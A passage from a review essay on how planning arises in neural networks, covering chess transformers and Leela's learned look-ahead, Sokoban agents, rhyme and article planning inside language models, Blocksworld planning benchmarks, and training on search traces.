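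The transformer never received a reward for winning a game, but this is a clear case of inherited selection. Stockfish produced each label by comparing continuations, assuming that each side would choose the better ones, and reducing the result to a single number. People supplied only the positions, so the network's knowledge of which moves are good came from the engine. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm. Ruoss and colleagues note that their method needs a strong oracle and is unlikely to do much better than that oracle.

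They also trained smaller networks, with 9 million parameters, to see which labels worked best. One learned to predict only Stockfish's preferred move (behaviour cloning), and another learned to predict the chance of winning from each position. The two networks chose Stockfish's preferred move about equally often, 56.7% and 58.5% of the time, but the cloned network solved 65.7% of the puzzles and the other solved 77.5%. The cloned network was also about 260 Elo points weaker in games. As in Go, agreement with an expert was a poor measure of strength. A network will sometimes miss the best move, and a label that names only that move doesn't show whether the second-best is nearly as good or loses the queen.

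Giving Stockfish more time to label the training data made little difference to the small network's puzzle score, which was 84.0% with 50 milliseconds per move and 83.3% with 500. At least for models this small, the limit seems to have been the network's ability to learn from the engine rather than the quality of the engine's judgements.

### How weak players can produce a stronger model

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers on ordinary human games instead of engine output. The models, with 50 million parameters each, learned to predict the next character in records of Lichess games. These records contained only the moves and the final result, not the board or the rules. Each model's training games came only from players below a maximum rating of 1000, 1300 or 1500, which excluded the strongest players.

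The models capped at 1000 and 1300 played at about 1500, better than anyone whose games they had learned from. They did so only at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable output almost every time. At a temperature of 1, a model instead draws each output according to its predicted probability.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose three players face the same position, and each finds the best move 40% of the time but otherwise makes a blunder of their own. A model that learns equally from all three ends up with the average of their probabilities:

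| | Best move | Blunder X | Blunder Y | Blunder Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| Player 3 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Model, separate blunders | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model, if everyone prefers X | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

Each player is more likely to blunder than to find the best move. At a temperature of 1, the model also finds the best move only 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the best move, because that is the only move on which the players agree. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote. In the last row, where the players share a blunder, the vote makes the model blunder every time.

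They prove that, in their simplified setting, a model must sample at low temperature to outperform every player it imitates. A model that reproduces the average of its players' choices earns the average of their rewards, so at least one player must do as well as the model. Low temperature makes the model favour the most popular move, which helps if those moves are better overall than the choices of the best single player. This can happen when one skilled player makes random mistakes, or when different players are good at different kinds of position. In real games, most positions after about move 15 are unique, so the network can't learn the most popular move from repeated examples and has to generalise from similar positions.

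The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. In games by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to just under 40%, with gains of more than five percentage points in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote removes occasional serious blunders and leaves most moves about as good as before.

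The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, and found that players' choices in common positions became more alike as the rating cap rose. The evidence for this explanation is fairly thin because it comes from only three models. The results would look much the same if a network of this size could not play much better than 1500 anyway.

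The method can only recover moves that the players already tend to favour. Zhang and colleagues say that it removes errors and isn't evidence of new abstract reasoning. Their theory also assumes that the positions in testing resemble those in training, and they say it can't cover reasoning until it drops that assumption. Still, the result shows that a model can surpass every player it imitates, without a reward or an engine. But we can't tell from a rating of 1500 whether the model looks ahead or has only learned good habits.

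### Looking ahead inside Leela's network

A network could play strong chess using only a large set of rules of thumb about the current position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's policy network does more than this. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and they ran it without Leela's external search. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a much weaker one did not.

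In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. If the network uses look-ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it moves the knight to g6.

The transformer keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes this possible to test. Jenner and colleagues altered the board slightly, so that the winning move no longer worked, and ran the network on the altered position. They then ran it on the original position, but replaced the activations for a single square with those from the altered board. They did this for every square and layer across the puzzles, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct first move. The effect was unusually large for the square of the player's next move, such as h4 in the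 example. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding those of the first move and the alteration, lowered them by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a likely route for this information. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often linked the square of the later move to the square of the first. Cutting this link lowered the log odds of the correct first move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads followed the movement patterns of particular pieces, such as the squares a knight could reach. Cutting the links through which these heads could carry the consequences of the later move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Cutting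 links for other types of piece had little effect.

A probe, a small model trained to read information from the network's activations, identified the square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. A probe alone can't provide causal evidence, but the interventions do.

The evidence covers a narrow range of positions. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that should require look-ahead, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply is to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the other puzzles. The researchers also examined only the best line of play, so their experiments don't show that the network compares several lines as a search program does.

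The network may also look ahead without reliably acting on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these analyses on what it calls forgotten puzzles and concludes that the look-ahead works on them, but learned priors override it.

This network learned to look ahead through supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, although Leela comes from a self-play project. Jenner and colleagues explain in an appendix that it was trained on the search results of an earlier network. Like the transformer that copied Stockfish, it learned to predict the output of a search. Apparently, doing some of the looking ahead itself worked best for predicting that output in difficult positions.

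It is harder to judge whether human games would have the same effect. Strong players also look ahead, so a network should predict their sacrifices better if it computes what comes next. But human moves are noisier targets, and weak players often miss the combinations that require the most calculation. Repeating the same interventions on a network trained only on human moves would test this directly.

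### Plans learned from reward

Some Sokoban agents learn without any search to copy. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network that learns the game by model-free reinforcement learning, which means it gets no model of the game in which to try out moves and no planning algorithm to run.

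Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside this agent. They first used probes to find concepts useful for planning in its activations, then traced how plans formed there. Finally, they intervened on these plans and confirmed that this affected the agent's behaviour, so the plans helped determine how it played.

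The agent began to form plans at about the same time in training as it began to do better when given extra computation at test time. We would expect this if the agent uses the extra time to improve its plan, since extra time would do little to improve a fixed set of reactions. Its planning resembled a bidirectional search that extends several partial plans in parallel, both forward from the current position and backward from the goal. Working backward from the goal is also the easy way to solve the path-star task.

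Bush and colleagues present this as the first mechanistic evidence that model-free agents can learn to plan. It shows that reward can be enough to produce planning, even when nobody supplies examples of plans or the output of a search. That doesn't mean planning requires reward, since Leela's network learned to look ahead through prediction, although it was predicting the output of a search.

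## Choosing a rhyme in advance: planning inside language models

Leela's chess network learned to look ahead by predicting the output of a search. A language model learns mostly from human writing, which rarely shows how people chose their words. Rhyming verse is a convenient place to look for planning in such a model, because the last word of a line often has to rhyme with an earlier line.

The standard example is a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have written plausible words one at a time and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line to end with it. Either process could produce the same line, so the evidence has to come from the model's activations.

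### Suppressing the planned word

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, broke Haiku's activations down into features, each of which ideally responds to a single concept. At the line break after "grab it", before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme, Haiku used "green" instead of a rhyme.

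Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break also changed the words before the rhyme, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", which suits the new ending. If Haiku had been improvising, most of the second line should have stayed the same. This is good but limited evidence of planning. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that it consists of a few examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Anthropic had also trained Haiku further after pretraining, so its planning could have come from either stage.

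### "An accountant" in models of different sizes

Hanna and Ameisen based their forward and backward conditions for latent planning on this experiment. They tested five open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an accountant".

The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models sometimes chose "an" where it was correct, and the 14B model did so more than 80% of the time. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying these features' activation by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. These mid-sized models seem to have had the same mechanism, but far fewer of the planning features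 were active when they failed.

Because models might simply treat "an accountant" as one long word, Hanna and Ameisen also used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue "is 1". The 8B and 14B models always chose "is" correctly. Smaller models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the verb. Models did worse on a Spanish test, where the noun determines whether "el" or "la" comes before it. None chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and few planning features were active.

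Couplets require a longer plan. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which satisfies the forward condition. But the altered second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original ones did. The models apparently began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme sound near the end, which is close to improvisation.

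The models showed some signs of shorter plans. Strengthening a feature for "night" in an unrelated story could make a model write "in the night", with "in the" chosen to fit. Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of such attempts produced the word in a coherent sentence adapted to it.

### When a probe finds a plan that the model doesn't use

At the line break, attention may copy the sound of the previous word into the activations. A probe could then predict the rhyme from those activations, even if the model doesn't use the copy and later attends to the original word instead.

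Hanna and Ameisen demonstrated this problem using stories. They gave models an opening sentence and asked for another that introduced an animal. For some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four common animals would appear. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, a technique called activation patching. The story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. One sentence introduced "a small, curious fox". Those adjectives suit many animals, so writing them requires no planning.

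*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) made the same comparison for couplets in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes at the line break predicted the rhyme word, which came about eight tokens later on average, and the signal was stronger in the larger models of each family. In ordinary text, probes at that distance did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models seem to carry this information specifically for rhyme.

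Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model switched to that rhyme, as a percentage of 100 samples from five pairs of prompts.

| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Patching at the line break never succeeded more than 7% of the time in the other ten models. Only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the information there. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, control of the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break, mostly through five attention heads. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between 67% and 7% is too large to be explained by sampling.

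Intervention can also miss information that a model uses, because if the model stores it in two places, changing one copy may have little effect. When Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma3 27B from attending to either the last word or the line break, it still planned well using the other.

### Why one study finds planning in 23 models and another in one

Maar and colleagues, who report planning in all 23 open models they tested, disagree with Ma and Rui about what counts as planning, but the two studies' measurements largely agree. Maar and colleagues used steering, in which they averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did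 not test, and Gemma3 27B.

Changing the rhyme by steering the last word is weak evidence by itself. A model that improvises would also look back at that word when it needs a rhyme, so it too would switch. The evidence has to come from the words in between, as in this example from Gemma2 9B:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| First line | Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing |
| Normal second line | Soaring above where true joy will sing |
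| Second line when steered towards "-ight" | Soaring above bathed in a golden light |

Maar and colleagues tested whether such lines lead to their rhymes by removing the first line and the final word, then having each model supply a new final word. Without the first line, the models had no rhyme to match, but every model still chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as normal lines led to theirs.

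This is better evidence for backward planning, though the steering may also have changed the subject of the line. Words such as "light", "night" and "bright" have related meanings, so adding the average for "-ight" could make a model write about light. A line about light often ends in "light". The researchers replaced training lines where one final word dominated, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

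The test also differs from the one in which Hanna and Ameisen found a negative result. They kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while checking whether the altered line helped it produce that rhyme, so the steering might have hidden a modest contribution from the line. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their result for Gemma-3-27B doesn't show whether the earlier words prepare for it.

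Models that plan a rhyme usually plan a sound rather than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer a line towards "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they could shift the probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Smaller models may not plan the couplet at all. Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, the model's features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word. The model therefore improvised the rhyme, whereas Haiku would have planned it.

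### Does the planning come from pretraining?

These experiments bear on prediction alone only if base models plan too. The studies differ in which models they tested:

| Study | Models | Base or post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Post-trained |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Post-trained; base versions only for the choice of "an" or "is" |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Both, except for Qwen3 32B, which has no public base version |
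| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Not stated |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* | Gemma-2-2B | Both for code; post-trained only for the couplet |

The strongest evidence of planning in base models comes from Maar and colleagues. Steering changed both the rhymes and the choice between "a" and "an" in both base and tuned models. The base and tuned versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B also responded to steering at the line break, so post-training can't have created that mechanism. But instruction-tuned models rhymed more reliably and generally scored higher on the measures of planning.

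Hanna and Ameisen found no consistent advantage for either base or instruction-tuned models. Base models were slightly better at choosing "an", while only the instruction-tuned models became reliable at choosing "is" after a subtraction. The researchers suggest that the first task resembles pretraining text and the second resembles the mathematics emphasised in instruction tuning. They didn't examine the base models' activations on these tasks, so the correct answers alone can't confirm that those models planned.

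For the comparison on code, the researchers examined the internal features of both versions of Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second value, which Python numbers as item 1. Just before the tuned model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature for the later "1" was already active. When they suppressed it, the model closed the bracket without writing a rule, and the program failed its tests.

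The tuned model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. This comparison overstates the benefit of tuning, because the researchers had selected tasks that the tuned model could solve. In one of the failures, the base model had two plans at once, one for the correct formula and one for a wrong formula with a minus sign. Suppressing the feature for the minus sign made the model produce the correct answer. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan but doesn't create planning.

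A base model can still learn from examples that people have already selected. Poets and often editors have approved published poems, and working code has usually passed some test. But the model received no score for reaching a rhyme or a correct program.

### Why the loss can reward planning

Planning ahead to the noun in "an accountant" improves the prediction of the very next token, "an". Of Hanna and Ameisen's 458 nouns, 105 take "an". A model that used only this proportion would give "an" a probability of 23%, and its average loss on the article would be about 0.54 nats. Determining the noun first could bring that loss close to zero.

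A rhyme is different, because knowing it at the line break barely helps the model predict that the second line starts with "His". But the loss is a sum over all tokens, and attention lets later predictions use activations from earlier positions. The loss on "rabbit" therefore depends partly on what the model computed at the line break. Training can change that earlier computation to improve the later prediction, even if the change doesn't help predict the next word.

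In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways early computation can help predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token because it will help with a later one. Breadcrumbs are features that best predict the next token and also happen to help with later ones. A rhyme stored at the line break looks more like pre-caching. The feature for "accountant" immediately helps predict "an", so it could be a breadcrumb even though it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

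Planning may reduce the training loss only slightly. If the model wrongly predicts "a", teacher forcing still supplies "an" from the training text, and the model can continue from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models therefore learn simpler ways to reduce the loss first. They also suggest that on-policy reinforcement learning might encourage planning more, because a model must then continue from its own early mistakes, but they didn't test this. The higher scores of instruction-tuned models are weak evidence for it, since instruction tuning can consist entirely of imitating example responses.

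The plans in these experiments are very short. "Accountant" came just after the article it determined, Haiku's "rabbit" was six tokens away, and the "1" in the sorting program came eight tokens after the comma. Each plan is also little more than a word, a number or a sound. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning several tokens ahead was rare even in Qwen-3 14B, although it was more common in larger models. A problem with dozens of dependent steps would require a much longer plan, which a model can write out instead of holding in its activations.

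## Blocksworld: written plans before and after reasoning models

In Blocksworld, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, one block at a time. Blocksworld is a standard problem in automated planning, the study of how to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It suits language models because they can write out a long plan and a program can check it.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives an example with four blocks. The blue block is on top of the orange block, and the red and yellow blocks are on the table. The goal is to have the orange block on top of the blue block. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it.

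| Action | Mystery version | Must be true before | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c | Blue is on orange and clear; hand empty | Hand holds blue; orange is clear |
| Put down blue | Succumb b | Hand holds blue | Blue is on the table and clear; hand empty |
| Pick up orange | Attack c | Orange is on the table and clear; hand empty | Hand holds orange |
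| Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b | Hand holds orange; blue is clear | Orange is on blue; hand empty |

A program called VAL validates such plans. It starts with the set of facts that are true at the beginning, checks that the first action's requirements are among them, and then updates the set:

new facts = (old facts − facts the action makes false) ∪ facts the action makes true

VAL repeats this for each action and accepts the plan if the final set contains the goal. A plan that started by picking up orange would fail immediately, because blue is on top of it. A plan can also fail when every move is legal. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) points out that a model can make legal moves for many steps while taking apart a stack it needs. Wang and colleagues count 73 possible arrangements of four blocks and 501 of five.

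The Mystery version keeps the same rules but renames their terms. For example, "on top of" becomes "craves" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, a program that searches for a plan using only the formal rules. It also shouldn't much affect a language model that works from the rules in its prompt, but a model that relies on familiar text about blocks should do much worse.

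### PlanBench and the retrieval view

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues introduced these tests in *PlanBench* (2022), where even GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld tests. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they reported that most people could solve Blocksworld problems, and that the models' scores fell sharply when the actions and objects were renamed.

The group kept testing new models on the same 600 problems, which have three to five blocks. The table gives the percentage solved without an example in the prompt, and a dash means no reported result.

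| System | Blocksworld | Mystery | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 0.8 | – |
| o1-mini | 56.6 | 19.1 | – |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first three models learned mainly through prediction and instruction tuning. They also had some reinforcement learning from human feedback, but this rewards answers people prefer and doesn't check whether a plan works.

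Kambhampati argues that such models produce plans by approximate retrieval, recalling something similar from their training text instead of working out what each action would do. The Mystery scores fit this view. So does a further test by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reached only 10% even though the prompt included a translation into ordinary Blocksworld terms. Language models are good at translating, so a model that could combine translation with planning should have closed much of the gap.

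### What o1-preview could and couldn't do

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, writes a long hidden chain of thought before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within about a week. In case the Mystery wording had leaked into the model's training data, they also wrote a version with random strings as names. o1-preview scored 37.3% on that version, far below its score on ordinary Blocksworld, but earlier models had scored zero.

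The 600 problems need plans of 2 to 16 steps. o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that need at least 20 steps, and most of the ones it solved need fewer than 28 steps. The model seemed to have a limit on its hidden reasoning, which may have lowered this score.

The researchers also made 100 problems impossible, for example by requiring each of two blocks to be on top of the other. The model recognised 27 of them and wrote a full plan for 54. In one answer it said block a was on c because a was on b and b was on c. With random names, it recognised only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

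It also cost far more, at $42.12 per 100 problems compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward solved every solvable problem in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

### Newer models against classical planners

These limits were soon out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains, each with its own rules. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per problem, without tools, and each classical planner had 30 minutes on one processor core. The researchers also replaced every name with a random string. The table shows how many problems each system solved. It includes a Gemini model from 2026 that the researchers added in a revision.

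| System | Standard names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's total is impressive because Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini's lead came from certain domains, especially those where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. It solved 44 of 45 problems about serving sandwiches, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 of 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 31. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. The classical planners still use far less computation.

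In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemini 3 Pro solves large Blocksworld problems, which they compared to the path-star task. The prompt lists facts such as "b7 is on b4" in random order, so to uncover a block the model has to trace its tower upward, one lookup at a time. Unlike the models in the path-star experiments, Gemini can write out this trace before it chooses its first move.

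If each block in the goal starts in a different tower, the shortest plan has a simple length:

steps = 2 × (total number of blocks on top of the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

In one problem, the goal was to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks covered b3 and three covered b16, so the shortest plan had 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 steps. Gemini's successful answers used a steady ratio of about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, or roughly 1,000 tokens for a problem this size. This suggests Gemini worked through the towers step by step.

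Gemini solved some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while two classical planners solved none beyond about 25, although they had only 60 seconds per problem. These problems also split into separate tasks of digging out blocks, which makes them easier than their size suggests. When two goal blocks shared a tower, Gemini's valid plans were about 25–35% longer than necessary. The paper's description of Gemini's plans as almost perfectly optimal looks too strong, because the paper also reports that Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in the standard many-goal set and only 21% optimally.

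### Replies to the retrieval view

The results with random names are the best evidence against pure retrieval, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when the names in them were meaningless. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, so it could have recalled a known strategy for those. But its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success.

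Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld further by turning it into a problem about detaching and attaching nodes in a graph. Gemini 3 Pro still solved large problems, though it began to fail earlier. They say they can't rule out that the model simply applied a pattern repeatedly.

In its Blocksworld answers, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. It may well have learned this strategy from its training text, but using it would still take more than retrieving a plan, because the model has to find the right order for hundreds of blocks it has never seen arranged that way. This counts as reasoning by the standard of composing learned steps to solve longer, unseen tasks.

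Kambhampati had already softened his view for o1, which he and his coauthors described as an approximate reasoner. His group now objects mainly to how people interpret chains of thought. In *Position* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue against treating these intermediate tokens as showing how a model thinks. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam and Kambhampati trained transformers from scratch on a formal solver's traces. Other models, trained on corrupted traces unrelated to the problem, performed about as well, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. This is a good reason to be careful with the summaries of Gemini's reasoning that Bohnet and colleagues use as evidence, though it doesn't explain away the valid plans Gemini produced.

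### Was it reinforcement learning?

GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the standard problems and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning problems is the likely cause of the difference. Reinforcement learning is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison can't isolate its effect, because the models may also differ in size and training data. Reasoning models also use many more tokens on each problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

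The extra tokens matter by themselves. The published version of the o1 study, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam et al., 2025), reports that other ways of using more computation on each answer did just as well as o1 at the same price. In earlier tests, Kambhampati's group paired ordinary language models with a checker that tests their proposed plans, and this reached 82% on a subset of the Blocksworld problems. This method also selects by outcome, but it does so while the system is answering and leaves the model unchanged.

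In *CARL* (2026), reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on several planning benchmarks. The researchers suggest this is because the reference answers often contain only the finished plan, so the model has no reasoning to imitate, and because they usually give one plan where several would work. Better demonstrations might fix both problems.

### Supervised training on step-by-step plans

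An early model learned very little from finished plans. In an earlier paper also titled *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with plans. The fine-tuned model solved 16.4% of 500 new problems.

*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La et al., 2025) instead trained models to explain each step. The method, PDDL-Instruct, has two phases. The model first learns from correct and deliberately incorrect plans, with explanations of why each action is or isn't allowed. It then writes its own plans, including the state after every action. VAL checks these plans, and the model trains further on VAL's feedback, for up to 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage of 100 test problems that Llama-3-8B solved in each domain.

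| Training | Blocksworld | Mystery | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 1 | 11 |
| First phase only | 78 | 32 | 23 |
| Both phases, VAL reports valid or invalid | 89 | 49 | 72 |
| Both phases, VAL explains each error | 94 | 64 | 79 |

The 94% therefore depends on a checker correcting the model's own attempts as well as on imitation. The first phase is closer to imitation, though it still needs data sorted into valid and invalid plans. It accounts for most of the improvement in Blocksworld but little of it in Logistics. VAL's explanations give the model more information than a reward would, because they identify which requirement an action failed to meet.

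Showing a model how to recover from mistakes can also help. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Qwen3-4B could not solve the Blocksworld tasks at first. Training on correct plans alone raised its score to 29%, and training that included backtracking raised it to 50%. Nearly 700 tasks were solved only by the version trained with backtracking, but backtracking contributed directly to just over 11% of those successes.

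Supervised training can also teach a model the rules. According to *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), models trained on valid plans represent whether an action is legal, sometimes even when their output probabilities don't reflect it. Adding random walks to the training data, which cover more of the possible states, improved this knowledge. Random walks don't aim at a goal, so learning the rules doesn't seem to require examples selected for success.

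Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also improved a model's knowledge of which moves are possible between the 73 arrangements of four blocks. Their model practised on every pair of arrangements, so wider coverage may explain some of its improvement too.

### The same small model trained both ways

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen-3-1.7B on problems from ten domains. A classical planner wrote the example plans and the validator VAL checked every one, so even the imitation runs used plans selected for correctness. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote three plans per problem and VAL's check determined the reward. The original model earned almost no rewards, so the researchers first gave it one pass of supervised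 training.

The reinforcement learning run used a compact format without time stamps or brackets. The table shows the percentage of valid plans in each setting.

| Training | Ten known domains | Blocksworld only | Two new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, standard format | 82.9 | 90 | 0 |
| Imitation, compact format | 72.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, compact format | 78.1 | 92 | 0 |
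| Imitation, new random names in each problem | 71.4 | 100 | 0 |

In the compact format, reinforcement learning did better than more imitation, but imitation in the standard format did best overall. The single-domain scores are unreliable, because the researchers ran each setting only once and the standard-format model's Blocksworld score fell from 96% to 50% and then rose to 90% over three passes through the data.

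The fine-tuned planner in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) had never seen renamed problems, and it scored zero on them because it kept writing the ordinary Blocksworld actions. Belcamino and colleagues trained their model on names that changed from problem to problem, so it could not rely on specific names, and it scored 100% with random ones. Failure on Mystery problems can therefore come from the training data rather than from prediction itself.

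Neither imitation nor reward training carried over to new domains. The models wrote mostly legal actions there, but their plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the small model or the narrow range of domains rather than the training method.

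## Training on a model's own successes: from STaR to rewards during pretraining

In the Blocksworld experiments, a model that practised backtracking solved more tasks than one that saw only correct plans. Ordinary text contains little backtracking, because people usually publish a solution without the failed attempts that led to it. Two studies from 2024 trained models from scratch to imitate whole searches, including the failed attempts, then trained them further on the best of their own output.

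### Imitating a search, dead ends included

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target and must use each number once. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a small example, reaching 10 from 2, 3 and 5. A depth-first search follows one choice until it fails, then goes back and tries another:

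```
2 × 5 = 10      leaves 3, 10
    3 + 10 = 13     miss
    10 − 3 = 7      miss
back to 2, 3, 5
2 × 3 = 6       leaves 5, 6
    5 + 6 = 11      miss
    6 − 5 = 1       miss
back to 2, 3, 5
2 + 3 = 5       leaves 5, 5
    5 + 5 = 10      solved
```

The first step reaches 10 but leaves the 3 unused. A training text with only the optimal solution would contain 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. A model trained on such texts has to write "2 + 3" before it has tried anything, which takes the same kind of look-ahead as choosing the first node in the path-star task.

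Gandhi and colleagues used four numbers per problem, which allows 24 first steps and 1,152 complete sequences. They generated 500,000 searches with twelve simple search programs, and only 57% of the searches reached the target. They trained one model with 250 million parameters to predict these searches, including the failed ones, and another of the same size on the optimal solutions to all 500,000 problems. On problems with new inputs, the search model solved 51.3% and the solution-only model solved 25.7%.

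The better model was trained on less selected data, in the narrower sense of inherited selection. Its data included the 43% of searches that failed, while the other model's examples were all correct. However, people designed the search programs, so the better model still inherited a competent method.

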